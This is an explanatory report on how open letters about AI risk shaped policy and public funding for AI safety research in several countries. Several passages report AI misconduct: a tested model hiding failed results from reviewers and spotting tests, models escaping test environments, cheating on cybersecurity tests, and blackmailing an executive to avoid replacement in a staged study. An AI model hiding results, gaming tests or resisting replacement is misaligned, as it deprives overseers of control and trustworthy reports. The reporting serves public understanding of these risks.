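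Burnham gave other reasons. His office credits talks with AISI and the heads of AI companies, and doesn't mention the lawmakers. He had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days before the hearing. A cyberattack had also just hit the government department that pays pensions and benefits, and Burnham said the attackers had probably used AI tools. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), he told MPs there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

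He relied most on a different kind of letter, which the AI Security Institute (2026) sent him on 29 November and he had published the next day. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, signed it. Their main conclusion, quoted in *Burnham: AI is nearing a 'dangerous tipping point'* (Self, 2026), was that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they called this highly uncertain. They added that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only once it was under way.

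Like Einstein's letter, this was a short private warning to a head of government, but its writers already worked for him. Burnham quoted it to MPs, which shows that it influenced his speech. It probably didn't give him the idea for the compact. The letter is dated one day before he announced a cabinet committee, a list of guardrails and a G20 agreement, which a government can hardly plan overnight. More likely, Burnham and the institute had been discussing the subject for some time, and the letter gave him something to show Parliament. De Zoete, who had also advised Sunak on AI at the time of the Bletchley summit, didn't need an open letter to get the prime minister's attention.

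The public letters may have helped indirectly. Burnham found it "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown in importance as an issue since he took office in July. The economists, the company employees, the Royal Society's mathematicians and the 70 lawmakers all published their letters in those months, but the Hugging Face breach, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and the cyberattacks also happened then. Nobody can separate the effect of the letters from that of the events that inspired them.

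### Congress and the White House

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The claim in the article's title is close to Dean Ball's earlier complaint about such laws.

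The bill came eleven months after FLI's *Statement on Superintelligence* and has the same main aim. The statement plausibly helped, because it showed that a ban had support from both the left and the right. But Sanders and Casar went further than the signatories by adding the precursor traits, the new department and the pause. The events of the summer might have been enough on their own to produce a similar bill.

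In November Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. Anthony Aguirre of FLI had asked every country for the same ban in September. FLI has its own staff working on US policy, so even if Casar got the idea from FLI, it may have come through them rather than through a letter. Neither ban has become law.

State politicians have come closest to echoing *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter of July 2026. Five weeks after it came out, the sponsors of AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California called for coordinated efforts "to pace the frontier of AI development" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They don't name the employees, and they cite recent incidents in which AI agents cheated on tests and hacked companies. But their phrase is so close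 to the letter's title that the letter very plausibly influenced it.

The employees had appealed to the US government. The legislators expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, so they appealed to the companies instead. They also wanted outsiders to be able to verify any agreement the companies made.

The federal government seems to have paid little attention to the employees. On 4 October, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on social media. He had met the leaders of the country's largest AI companies the week before, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). The task force's stated purpose is to ensure the United States "continues to lead the World" in AI, as quoted in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). Stan's *Trump names four officials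 to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reports that it has no legal authority.

The task force's members disagree about how much oversight AI needs. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes one camp around the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, who have quietly encouraged some oversight. The other camp, which includes Emil Michael of the Pentagon, is wary of regulation and of anything that slows development. Scott Kupor, one of the task force's leaders, told Curi that the worst mistake would be to make rules based on a fixed state of knowledge that then had unintended consequences. He and other officials favor outside audits and reports to company boards, which they think would put companies under pressure from securities law. The task force has 120 days, so it should finish around the beginning of February 2027.

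Kupor's argument could have supported the employees' request, because if rules go out of date quickly, it makes sense to fund tools that let a government slow development later. But he described the administration's goal as winning, and Trump had already rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Trump's rejection is hard to reconcile with the international effort the employees wanted his government to support, though it wasn't a reply to them. The claim that their letter led to the task force is unsupported.

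The closest match to their request is the Commerce Department's voluntary review of new models. According to Curi, it has covered the top models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The employees had already mentioned such work in their letter, so they can't take credit for it. Reviewing individual models also doesn't give anyone the means to slow down the whole industry.

The letter's caution may have made it easier to ignore. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Fortune that the signatories he had talked to didn't want a pause. An official could agree with the whole letter, point to the voluntary reviews and do nothing more.

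### The scientists' letter on containment

On 13 October 2026, scientists from 34 countries made a more technical request in *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). Its 420 signatories include Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and many computer security specialists. David Lie, a professor at the University of Toronto, said he and his colleagues had drafted it because AI models were breaking out of their test environments. He told BetaKit that they had first talked to people in both AI and security (*Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, 2026).

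The signatories made three recommendations. Organisations that develop or test models capable of hacking should contain them much more securely, at first by disconnecting them from the internet ("airgapping"). An international body should then set standards for safely giving such models more access, since an AI agent that can't go online is of limited use. Finally, developers should have to report every containment failure to this body, which would eventually publish the reports.

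This is a good request by the standards of open letters, because a company can airgap a test system before scientists solve alignment, and an inspector can check whether it has. Aviation accident investigators have long worked with compulsory reports, because airlines learn from each other's crashes and near misses.

News reports on the letter also mentioned several official positions, but none was a response to it. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) quoted Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, who said on the Friday before the letter came out that she considered the EU's AI Act sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. Two days later, still before the letter, the Trump administration lifted a block on US companies giving AISI early access to their models. In September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had suggested an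 international "technology stability board" with incident reporting.

Virkkunen's view would be a weak answer to the letter. The AI Act only covers models and companies connected to the EU market, but an AI agent that escapes from a test in California can attack a hospital in Brazil. The signatories wanted common standards and a shared record of failures, which no single region can create for everyone.

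Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, didn't sign. He has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than existential risks from AI, though he may have had other reasons for not signing. His general view is a weak objection to this letter, because its signatories wrote that the incidents could be seen as an "irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". Someone who thinks bad engineering is the whole problem should want better containment even more than someone who also worries about the models' goals.

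Two of Burnham's guardrails, quick incident reporting and independent checks, resemble what the scientists asked for, and AISI is to propose new international standards. But Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face had asked the UN Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents on 23 September, three weeks before the letter. The guardrails don't include the distinctive parts of the scientists' request, airgapping and a public record of failures. There is no evidence so far that the letter influenced the compact, although the standards may still show some influence.

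### The Paris Call and the UN appeal

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

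The evidence doesn't support crediting the scientists' letter with the shared alerts in the Paris Call. The Call came out four weeks after the letter, and shared alerts are a mild version of the compulsory reporting the letter asked for. But Canada and the companies had asked for incident reporting earlier, and diplomats usually need more than four weeks to negotiate a text among six governments and ten companies.

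In June 2023, two weeks after the extinction statement, UN secretary-general António Guterres said that scientists and experts had called on the world to act and had declared AI an existential threat on a par with nuclear war. He was clearly referring to the statement, which shows that it influenced what he said. Later that year he appointed an advisory body on AI, which recommended an international scientific panel, and the General Assembly set one up in 2025. The statement plausibly helped this process, but Guterres had been working on international rules for digital technology since before ChatGPT existed.

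In September 2026 he called for the "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell address to world leaders. A link to the employees' letter is plausible, because "pacing" is an unusual word for slowing down and they had put it in their title two months earlier. But politicians and company leaders were also using the word by then, and he may well have got it from one of them.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The September warning from the UN's own scientific panel had given him reason enough to act, and there is no evidence that the autumn's letters influenced his appeal. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to hold governments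 to the deadline.

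## Public money for AI safety research

It is easier to find out what a government funded after an open letter than whether the letter changed a minister's mind. No government had a research body for the risks of advanced AI until 2023, when Britain set one up. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count ten other countries that now have similar bodies. Most of these bodies have small budgets and mainly study existing AI.

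### The AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) began as a taskforce, for which the British government announced £100 million in April 2023, a month after the pause letter. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a later meeting, in May, at which the heads of three AI companies told Rishi Sunak that even they were surprised by the pace of progress. The taskforce was supposed to strengthen Britain's own AI industry as well as make AI safe, but it soon concentrated on safety, and Sunak made it a permanent institute in November, at the Bletchley summit.

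The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has recruited over 100 technical staff. Its researchers test new models before companies release them, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit them with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gives the American counterpart's budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, which puts AISI's at roughly $80 million. When the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name in February 2025, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told Parliament that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

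The British government can pay for excellent testers at the AI Security Institute (AISI), but it can't be sure they will have new models to test, because AISI can't force a company to hand one over. In September 2026 the White House asked American companies to hold back new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, and it took 17 days to restore access. AISI isn't asking for more power over companies. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), its staff offer to help the industry develop standards but say they don't want to impose requirements.

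### The directors' letter to the Prime Minister

In a four-page letter to Andy Burnham on 29 November 2026, AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, described what the institute's testers had found. They supported their warning about losing control with evidence of how much AI research AI systems already do. According to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), one of their examples was that OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares.

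De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that nobody knows how to make a model consistently do what its developers intend. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety methods would work on much more capable systems. They argued that as AI takes over more of the research, progress could speed up just as people become less able to monitor it.

They had test results to support this. When AISI evaluated OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the model hid failed results from reviewers. When it reviewed transcripts for safety violations that the testers already knew about, it missed them in 19% of cases, and in 51% when it could also read the model's written reasoning. The reasoning may have made bad behaviour sound justified. These misses are worrying because companies increasingly use AI to supervise AI. In 85% of runs, Astra suspected it was being tested, so it may behave differently when it doesn't suspect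 a test.

The letter also mentions AISI's research on hacking. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the length of the hacking tasks AI can complete by itself used to double every eight months. By February 2026 it was doubling in under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved even faster. If AI can do one-hour tasks today, it could do tasks of almost three hours in a year with a doubling time of eight months, or more than five hours with a doubling time of five months.

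Journalists quoted warnings and test results from the letter, but no request for money or legal powers. Burnham's response gave AISI the additional work of publishing proposals for international standards before G20 officials meet in Miami on 14–15 December, and of sharing its expertise with other countries.

### Grants from Britain

AISI also pays outside researchers. Its largest fund, the Alignment Project, had over £15 million in July 2025, according to AI Security Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the fund had passed £27 million and was supporting 60 projects in eight countries.

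Griffin (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*, reports that over 800 applicants from 42 countries competed for the 60 grants. About one in 13 succeeded, compared with about one in eight in FLI's 2015 competition. The winners work on mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. One is LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, which wants to build a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts things without having goals of its own. The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s official listing, *The Alignment Project*, gives a typical range of £50,000 to £1 million per project. The average grant can't be much above £450,000, and is lower if AISI kept some of the £27 million for its second round.

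Some of this money is private. OpenAI gave about £5.6 million, a fifth of the total, and Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic also contributed. Bengio and colleagues called for companies to pay for safety research. But a researcher who finds that OpenAI's methods can't work may need a second grant from a fund that OpenAI supports, so it matters that AISI's staff, not the donors, choose the projects.

AISI's other grants are smaller. *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects* (Cummings, 2026) describes 20 grants to study what happens when hospitals, energy grids and other important services rely on AI. AISI also runs a Challenge Fund, which offers up to £200,000 per project for work on unanswered questions in AI safety and security.

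Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI shouldn't become a research funder, because that would overstretch its technical staff. They would prefer it to work on one or two neglected subjects with the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds risky, ambitious research. One subject they suggest is verification, for which the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* wanted American support. Their worry about staff time is reasonable, but somebody has to judge 800 applications, and few other officials could recognise a good alignment proposal. Another agency could handle the paperwork and leave the technical judgement to AISI.

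### Safeguarded AI

ARIA has its own programme, Safeguarded AI, which began in 2024 with £59 million. Its researchers want to get useful work out of an AI system without having to trust it. For an electricity grid, the idea works roughly like this:

1. Engineers build a mathematical model of the grid, with help from AI.
2. They write down what must not happen, for example that the chance of a blackout must stay below a certain limit.
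3. An AI system proposes how to run the grid and supplies a proof that its plan meets the requirement.
4. A simple, reliable program checks the proof. If the proof fails, a conventional controller runs the grid instead.

This method applies the "verification" of the 2015 research priorities on a much larger scale. It has the same weakness, because the model of the world or the list of things to avoid may be wrong. Engineers understand electricity grids well enough to write both, but nobody can yet write them for an AI system that talks to millions of people. The method would therefore suit a superintelligence only if people restricted that system to narrow, well-understood jobs.

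ARIA's independence has become a political issue. Matt Clifford, its chair, took a senior role at Anthropic in 2026 and planned to keep both jobs. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, told the AI minister that this was a clear conflict of interest and asked what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

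### The United States

In 2023, the National Science Foundation (NSF) started Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a safety research programme with up to $20 million over two years, part of it from Open Philanthropy. University researchers could get up to $800,000 to develop machine learning systems that stay safe in conditions they weren't trained for. NSF's *Super Intelligence* puts the agency's spending on AI of all kinds at over $700 million a year, so the programme's $10 million a year was about 1.4% of that. NSF probably supports other safety research under different headings, but that share is close to the 1–3% of AI publications that deal with safety.

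NSF may soon have much less money for grants. The House of Representatives' 2027 spending bill would cut its total budget by 20%, and President Trump asked for a cut of nearly 55%, according to COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026).

The federal AI institute started in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It tests models, with particular attention to hacking and biological weapons. In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill to put the center into law and authorise $20 million a year. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called this "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet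 knew the right amount.

CAISSI has bigger problems than money. ABC News reported in November that it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, and that the White House had asked the agency's officials to report to it informally. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had already described a plan to move three senior officials. Some people hope that being closer to the president will bring more funding, while critics fear that he will soften findings the industry dislikes. Withholding research also undermines the main economic reason for public funding, which is that everyone can use the results. Some findings, such as a way to get weapon designs out of a model, have to stay secret, but that doesn't justify publishing nothing.

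### Canada, the EU, Singapore and China

Canada opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The research organisation CIFAR awards its grants, and the National Research Council does work the government requests. The money was part of a C$2.4 billion package for AI, mostly for computing power, so about 2% went to safety. The institute also contributes to the Alignment Project.

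The EU's AI Office, founded in 2024, mainly enforces the AI Act. In 2025 the European Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million for help assessing the most capable models for risks such as weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control. The contractors are supposed to produce tests that the regulator can use, whereas the Alignment Project pays for basic research.

Singapore's Digital Trust Centre, which Nanyang Technological University opened in 2022 with S$50 million from the government, has also been the national AI safety institute since 2024. Some of its work, such as analysing data without revealing personal information, has little to do with superintelligence.

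China has a network instead of a single institute. Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and other organisations presented the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025. The association represents China in discussions with foreign institutes but has not published a budget. Its members do state-funded safety research, which outsiders cannot easily separate from the members' other work.

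### The Australian institute

In July 2023 the campaign group Australians for AI Safety published an open letter to Ed Husic, Australia's industry and science minister. Its signatories, including academics, wanted the government to recognise that AI could have catastrophic consequences and to support safety research. They asked for a research body by name, so Australia is a good test of whether letters can produce one.

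At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Australia joined other governments in promising to work together through AI safety institutes. It still didn't have one when Australians for AI Safety organised a second letter before the May 2025 election. The signatories asked the next government to keep Australia's promise by creating an independent AI safety institute, and to pass an AI Act with binding rules for developers.

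The government announced the institute on 25 November 2025, saying it would assess new AI capabilities, advise ministers and regulators on risks, and work with its foreign counterparts. A week later, in its National AI Plan, the government set aside A$29.9 million and dropped the idea of a separate AI Act, preferring to rely mostly on existing laws. By March 2026 the institute was among the Alignment Project's backers, according to *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026).

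The claim that the letters helped is plausible, because the second letter made a specific request eight months before the announcement. However, the signatories were asking the government to keep a promise it had already made abroad, and Australia would have looked increasingly odd in a network of institutes without one of its own. The letter's main effect may have been to keep the promise from being forgotten. The government agreed to the cheap request and rejected the one that would have restricted companies.

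### The 2026 Singapore Consensus

Open letters usually call for "safety research" without specifying which projects should come first. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), published in July 2026, is much more detailed. It sets out the conclusions of a meeting that Singapore's government organised in May to encourage public and private investment in the field.

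More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. The steering committee included Bengio, Russell, Yao and Tegmark, who have all signed open letters about AI. Officials from Britain, the EU, Japan, South Korea and India took part in a personal capacity, but nobody from CAISSI is listed as a contributor. As with an open letter, readers can't tell how strongly each person supports each recommendation. But the contributors had to agree on a technical agenda, which is harder than agreeing that something is dangerous.

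The agenda has four parts. The first three say researchers should learn to assess risks, build systems that are trustworthy from the start, and control them once they are running. The fourth, which the 2025 edition didn't treat separately, is preparing society for failures and misuse. Casper and Mindermann explain that prevention clearly isn't enough because incidents have become so common.

They also sort the research into seven areas of policy:

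| Area | Examples of priorities | Public funding |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Harder tests, faster repair of software flaws | AISI and CAISSI test models |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Measuring how much AI helps an attacker, screening DNA orders | AISI and CAISSI test models |
| Child safety and sexual images | Filtering training data, detecting abuse | Little in the programmes described here |
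| Mental health | Preventing models from reinforcing harmful beliefs | Little in the programmes described here |
| AI agents in the economy | Containment, protection against hidden instructions | Some British grants on AI in important services |
| Open-weight models | Removing dangerous knowledge so that users can't put it back | Some testing, but no dedicated programme |
| Loss of control | Tests that work even if a model recognises them, checking AI that supervises AI | The Alignment Project, Safeguarded AI and AISI's own research |

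Public funding covers weapons, hacking and loss of control fairly well, though most of the money for loss of control comes from Britain. AISI's results on Astra show why testing in these areas matters, since a model that recognises a test can hide its abilities. The biggest funding gap is probably the safety of open-weight models, which Casper and Mindermann estimate are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. A company that sells access to closed models has little reason to make open ones safer.

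More research money wouldn't help every area equally. For child safety, Casper and Mindermann think the science is fairly mature and the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt it. They write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. This limits what the letters' proposals could achieve, because companies might not use the results even if a government doubled its research budget.

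### How the sums compare

The table converts foreign currencies into approximate US dollars. The last four rows are for comparison.

| Programme or sum | Started | Money |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, UK | 2023 | About $80 million a year |
| Alignment Project, UK and partners | 2025 | Over £27 million ($36 million), partly private |
| Safeguarded AI, UK | 2024 | £59 million ($79 million) over several years |
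| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, US | 2023 | Up to $20 million over two years, partly private |
| CAISSI, US | 2023 | $10 million a year |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | 2024 | C$50 million ($36 million) over five years |
| AI Office safety contracts, EU | 2025 | €9 million ($10 million) |
| Digital Trust Centre, Singapore | 2022 | S$50 million ($38 million) |
| AI Safety Institute, Australia | 2025 | A$29.9 million ($20 million) |
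| China AI Safety and Development Association | 2025 | No published budget |
| *A third of NSF's AI spending* | | *About $230 million a year* |
| *A third of US civilian agencies' AI research request for 2025* | | *About $1 billion a year* |
| *Genesis Mission, US* | *2025* | *Over $5 billion* |
| *Infrastructure spending by the largest cloud companies, 2025* | | *About $300 billion* |

The programmes outside China come to very roughly $150 million a year when their funding is spread over the years they cover. This total leaves out safety work funded from general research budgets, and it could easily be wrong by a third. Even so, if American civilian agencies alone spent a third of their AI research money on safety, as Bengio and colleagues asked, they would spend about seven times as much as all these programmes together.

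The cloud companies' spending is about 2,000 times the total, and it has grown since. Casper and Mindermann expect AI investment in 2026 to exceed the output of one of the world's 30 largest economies, which means more than about $500 billion. Most of this pays for data centres and chips, so it isn't a research budget, and nobody has suggested that governments match it. But spending on this scale means public researchers can study only a small part of what companies build.

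Governments also spend far more on developing and using AI than on making it safe. In Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister describes £1.6 billion for British AI companies and hardware, about 27 times AISI's annual budget. In the United States, the Genesis Mission's $5 billion for using AI in science is 500 times CAISI's annual budget. Kovac reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026) that the commitment came as overall federal research funding was about to fall.

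### How much of it concerns superintelligence

None of these programmes studies only superintelligence, but the Alignment Project and Safeguarded AI come closest. Their researchers look for methods that would still work on systems much more capable than today's. Together the two programmes account for about a quarter of the $150 million a year, or somewhat more if AISI's own work on alignment and control is included. Most of the rest goes to research on existing models and their effects, such as whether a new model can help a hacker or whether a hospital can rely on it.

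Research on today's models overlaps with research on more capable ones. A test that catches today's models hiding their mistakes is useful now, and it might give early warning of a more capable model that hides its goals. Since researchers can experiment only on systems that exist, it is reasonable for most of the money to go to work on those systems. There is a stronger case for changing the balance within the small American and European programmes, which mostly measure what models can do and fund little research into how to control more capable ones.

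On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" for artificial intelligence in general, so a search for the term in American budgets will now give very different results. The National Science Foundation accordingly describes itself as a major funder of super intelligence research since the early 1960s, when its grants went to the first generation of AI programs. Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, notes that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate.

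## The objection that the letters are politics, not science

Critics of the letters often say that the signatories are speaking as campaigners rather than scientists, but they mean different things by this. Some think the signatories have no evidence for the danger they warn about. Others think the letters help AI companies, draw attention away from harm that AI is already doing, or reduce the public's trust in science. A letter may deserve one of these complaints without deserving the others.

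Sceptics use open letters as well. In 2023, more than 1,370 people signed one denying that AI was an existential threat (Fortune, 2023). In November 2025, 73 scientists asked Ursula von der Leyen to withdraw her claim that AI would reach human-level reasoning by 2026. According to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025), they complained that she had relied on technology executives' marketing instead of scientific evidence. They were right that a chief executive's forecast is poor evidence, but the forecast has held up fairly well, since AI systems now solve research problems in mathematics that specialists had failed to solve.

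### Whether anyone has explained the danger

The extinction statement of May 2023 is the most open to the first complaint, because its 22 words name a catastrophe without explaining how it would happen. Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI at the University of Bath, objected to this in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*. He respected the signatories but thought they should explain how AI could kill eight billion people. He wrote that unemployment, misinformation and discrimination are serious but don't cause extinction.

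In a longer article that Stuff republished, Cristianini went through the eight categories of risk on the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) website. He thought only weaponisation had an obvious connection to extinction. CAIS's main worry in that category appeared to be chemical weapons, which international law already bans.

Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield was blunter, telling the Science Media Centre that there was no existential threat "or any evidence for one". Three years later, in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) made the same complaint about Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over the risk of extinction, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there. Hubinger had estimated a 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within about ten years. Jones wrote that there was no evidence of the self-improving AI that this forecast relied on.

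The signatories have an explanation, though it isn't in the statement. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* reports four routes to disaster that Yoshua Bengio described at the time. Someone might deliberately give an AI system a destructive goal, or people might specify a harmless goal badly. The system might adopt subgoals that help it finish a task but cause too much harm. AI systems might also compete in a way that favours the more selfish ones, as evolution does with animals.

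Some mathematics supports the argument from subgoals. Suppose an AI system can end up in any of four situations, one if it is switched off and the other three only if it stays on. If nothing is known about its goal, each situation is equally likely to be the one it values most, so there is a three in four chance that the system does better by staying on. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a much more general version in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Their theorem applies to systems that pursue a goal perfectly, and it assumes that the possible goals are spread fairly evenly. Companies don't choose goals at random and no real model is a perfect optimiser, so the theorem gives a reason to look for this behaviour but doesn't prove that it will occur.

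*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, has since tested 16 leading models by letting them manage the email of an invented company. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs and GPT-4.1 in 80%. The researchers had written the scenario so that blackmail was the obvious way to avoid being replaced, and they said they knew of no such case in real use. The experiment therefore shows that models can resort to blackmail under pressure, but it doesn't measure how often they do so outside the test.

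The incidents of the last two years are better evidence because nobody staged them. In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers, whom it linked to the Chinese state, using its Claude model against about 30 organisations. It estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work. In April 2026, Axios reports, the company revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades. In July OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Nobody had programmed them to attack another company, although Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute had assured the public in 2023 that AI systems are computer programs that "do what they are programmed to do".

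The AI Security Institute (AISI) found in July 2026 that every model it tested on cybersecurity cheated at least sometimes, according to Notebookcheck. Safety researchers had predicted for years that systems trained to score well would look for ways to do so without doing the task. Yann LeCun still blames the incidents mainly on bad engineering. Jones's point about self-improvement was out of date when he made it, because Anthropic had estimated in September that AI led about a quarter of its research and development. People still supervised that work, so AI wasn't yet improving itself alone.

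The last step of the explanation is the weakest. A model that steals the answers to a test is very far from one that kills everybody, and no experiment has shown that one leads to the other. Martyn Thomas, an emeritus professor at Gresham College, suggested imagining superintelligent aliens with internet access. He argued that it is prudent to treat them as a threat if nobody can prove that they couldn't wipe people out. This reasoning is too generous to the signatories, since nobody can prove most disasters impossible. A better argument is that a beginner playing a chess champion can be sure of losing without knowing which move will decide the game. But the comparison holds only if the champion is trying to win, so the argument still depends on whether a superintelligence would have harmful goals.

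Yampolskiy quotes a related objection by Michael Shermer, the founder of *Skeptic* magazine, who said that every doomsday scenario requires a long sequence of events and is prevented if any one of them doesn't happen. If a catastrophe takes six independent steps, each with a 50% chance, its probability is less than 2%, but at 80% per step it is 26%. The steps aren't independent either, since if AI escapes control once, it can probably do so again, and there may be several routes to catastrophe. Calculations of this kind can produce almost any number, which is a good reason to distrust both Hubinger's 10% and the sceptics' confidence that the answer is near zero.

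Yampolskiy thinks the risk from superintelligence is very serious, but he concedes part of the objection. He calls people who dismiss the dangers of existing AI "deniers". He thinks those who doubt the risk from superintelligence are badly mistaken too, but he calls them "sceptics", because the evidence for that risk is weaker and nobody can test a system that doesn't exist yet.

But forecasts of progress towards superintelligence can be tested. Chan and colleagues' projection that AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028, for example, can be checked when that date arrives. Governments can also write rules that don't depend on who is right. The University of Oxford's (2024) summary of the paper by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues describes requirements that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain milestones and relax if progress slows. Sceptics who expect AI to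 stall should therefore expect such rules to impose little burden.

### Whether the letters serve the AI companies

Companies could profit from a warning in two ways. It might hype their product by making it seem more powerful than it is, or it might lead to rules that burden competitors more than the companies themselves, which is a form of regulatory capture.

Joanna Bryson, who teaches ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, has long worried about a third benefit. With the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, she argued in 2017 that giving AI systems legal personhood would let people hide behind them to avoid liability. A warning about what "AI" might do could help companies in a similar way, by drawing attention to the machine instead of its manufacturer. Aitken made this criticism of the extinction statement. The criticism fits that statement, which doesn't mention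 developers, but not the pause letter, which called for companies to be liable for harm their systems cause.

Even the companies accuse each other of hype. In April 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI called talk about Anthropic's Mythos model "fear-based marketing". He compared it to announcing a bomb and then offering to "sell you a bomb shelter for $100m" (quoted in Hashim's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*). Three months later, OpenAI endorsed a letter about the dangers of automated AI research.

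That letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, is the hardest to defend on this point. Axios reports that, according to Altman, OpenAI helped shape its language. Fortune noted that the signatories include Dario Amodei and several other co-founders of Anthropic, Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. The letter looks more like a shared position of part of the industry than a staff protest. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, listed regulatory capture among the first criticisms of the letter, along with virtue signalling, naivety about China and the oddity of asking Washington to stop work that the companies could stop themselves.

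Robert O'Callahan, a programmer who signed, replied in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that everyone he knew on the list was sincere. He suspected that critics look for hidden motives partly because it would be disturbing if people really believed things were this serious. He may be right about his colleagues, but sincere people can still be biased, and a company may have its own reasons for endorsing a letter they sign.

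Capture usually works through fixed costs. A compulsory $5 million audit would take half the annual revenue of a company that earns $10 million, but only 0.01% of the revenue of one that earns $50 billion. Rules that apply only to the largest training runs don't have this effect, because small companies never reach the threshold. A halt at the frontier would hurt the leaders' growth most, although it would also protect them from being overtaken. Whether pacing helps large companies therefore depends on rules that nobody has written yet. The letter's text doesn't favour them, but the companies will certainly try to influence the details.

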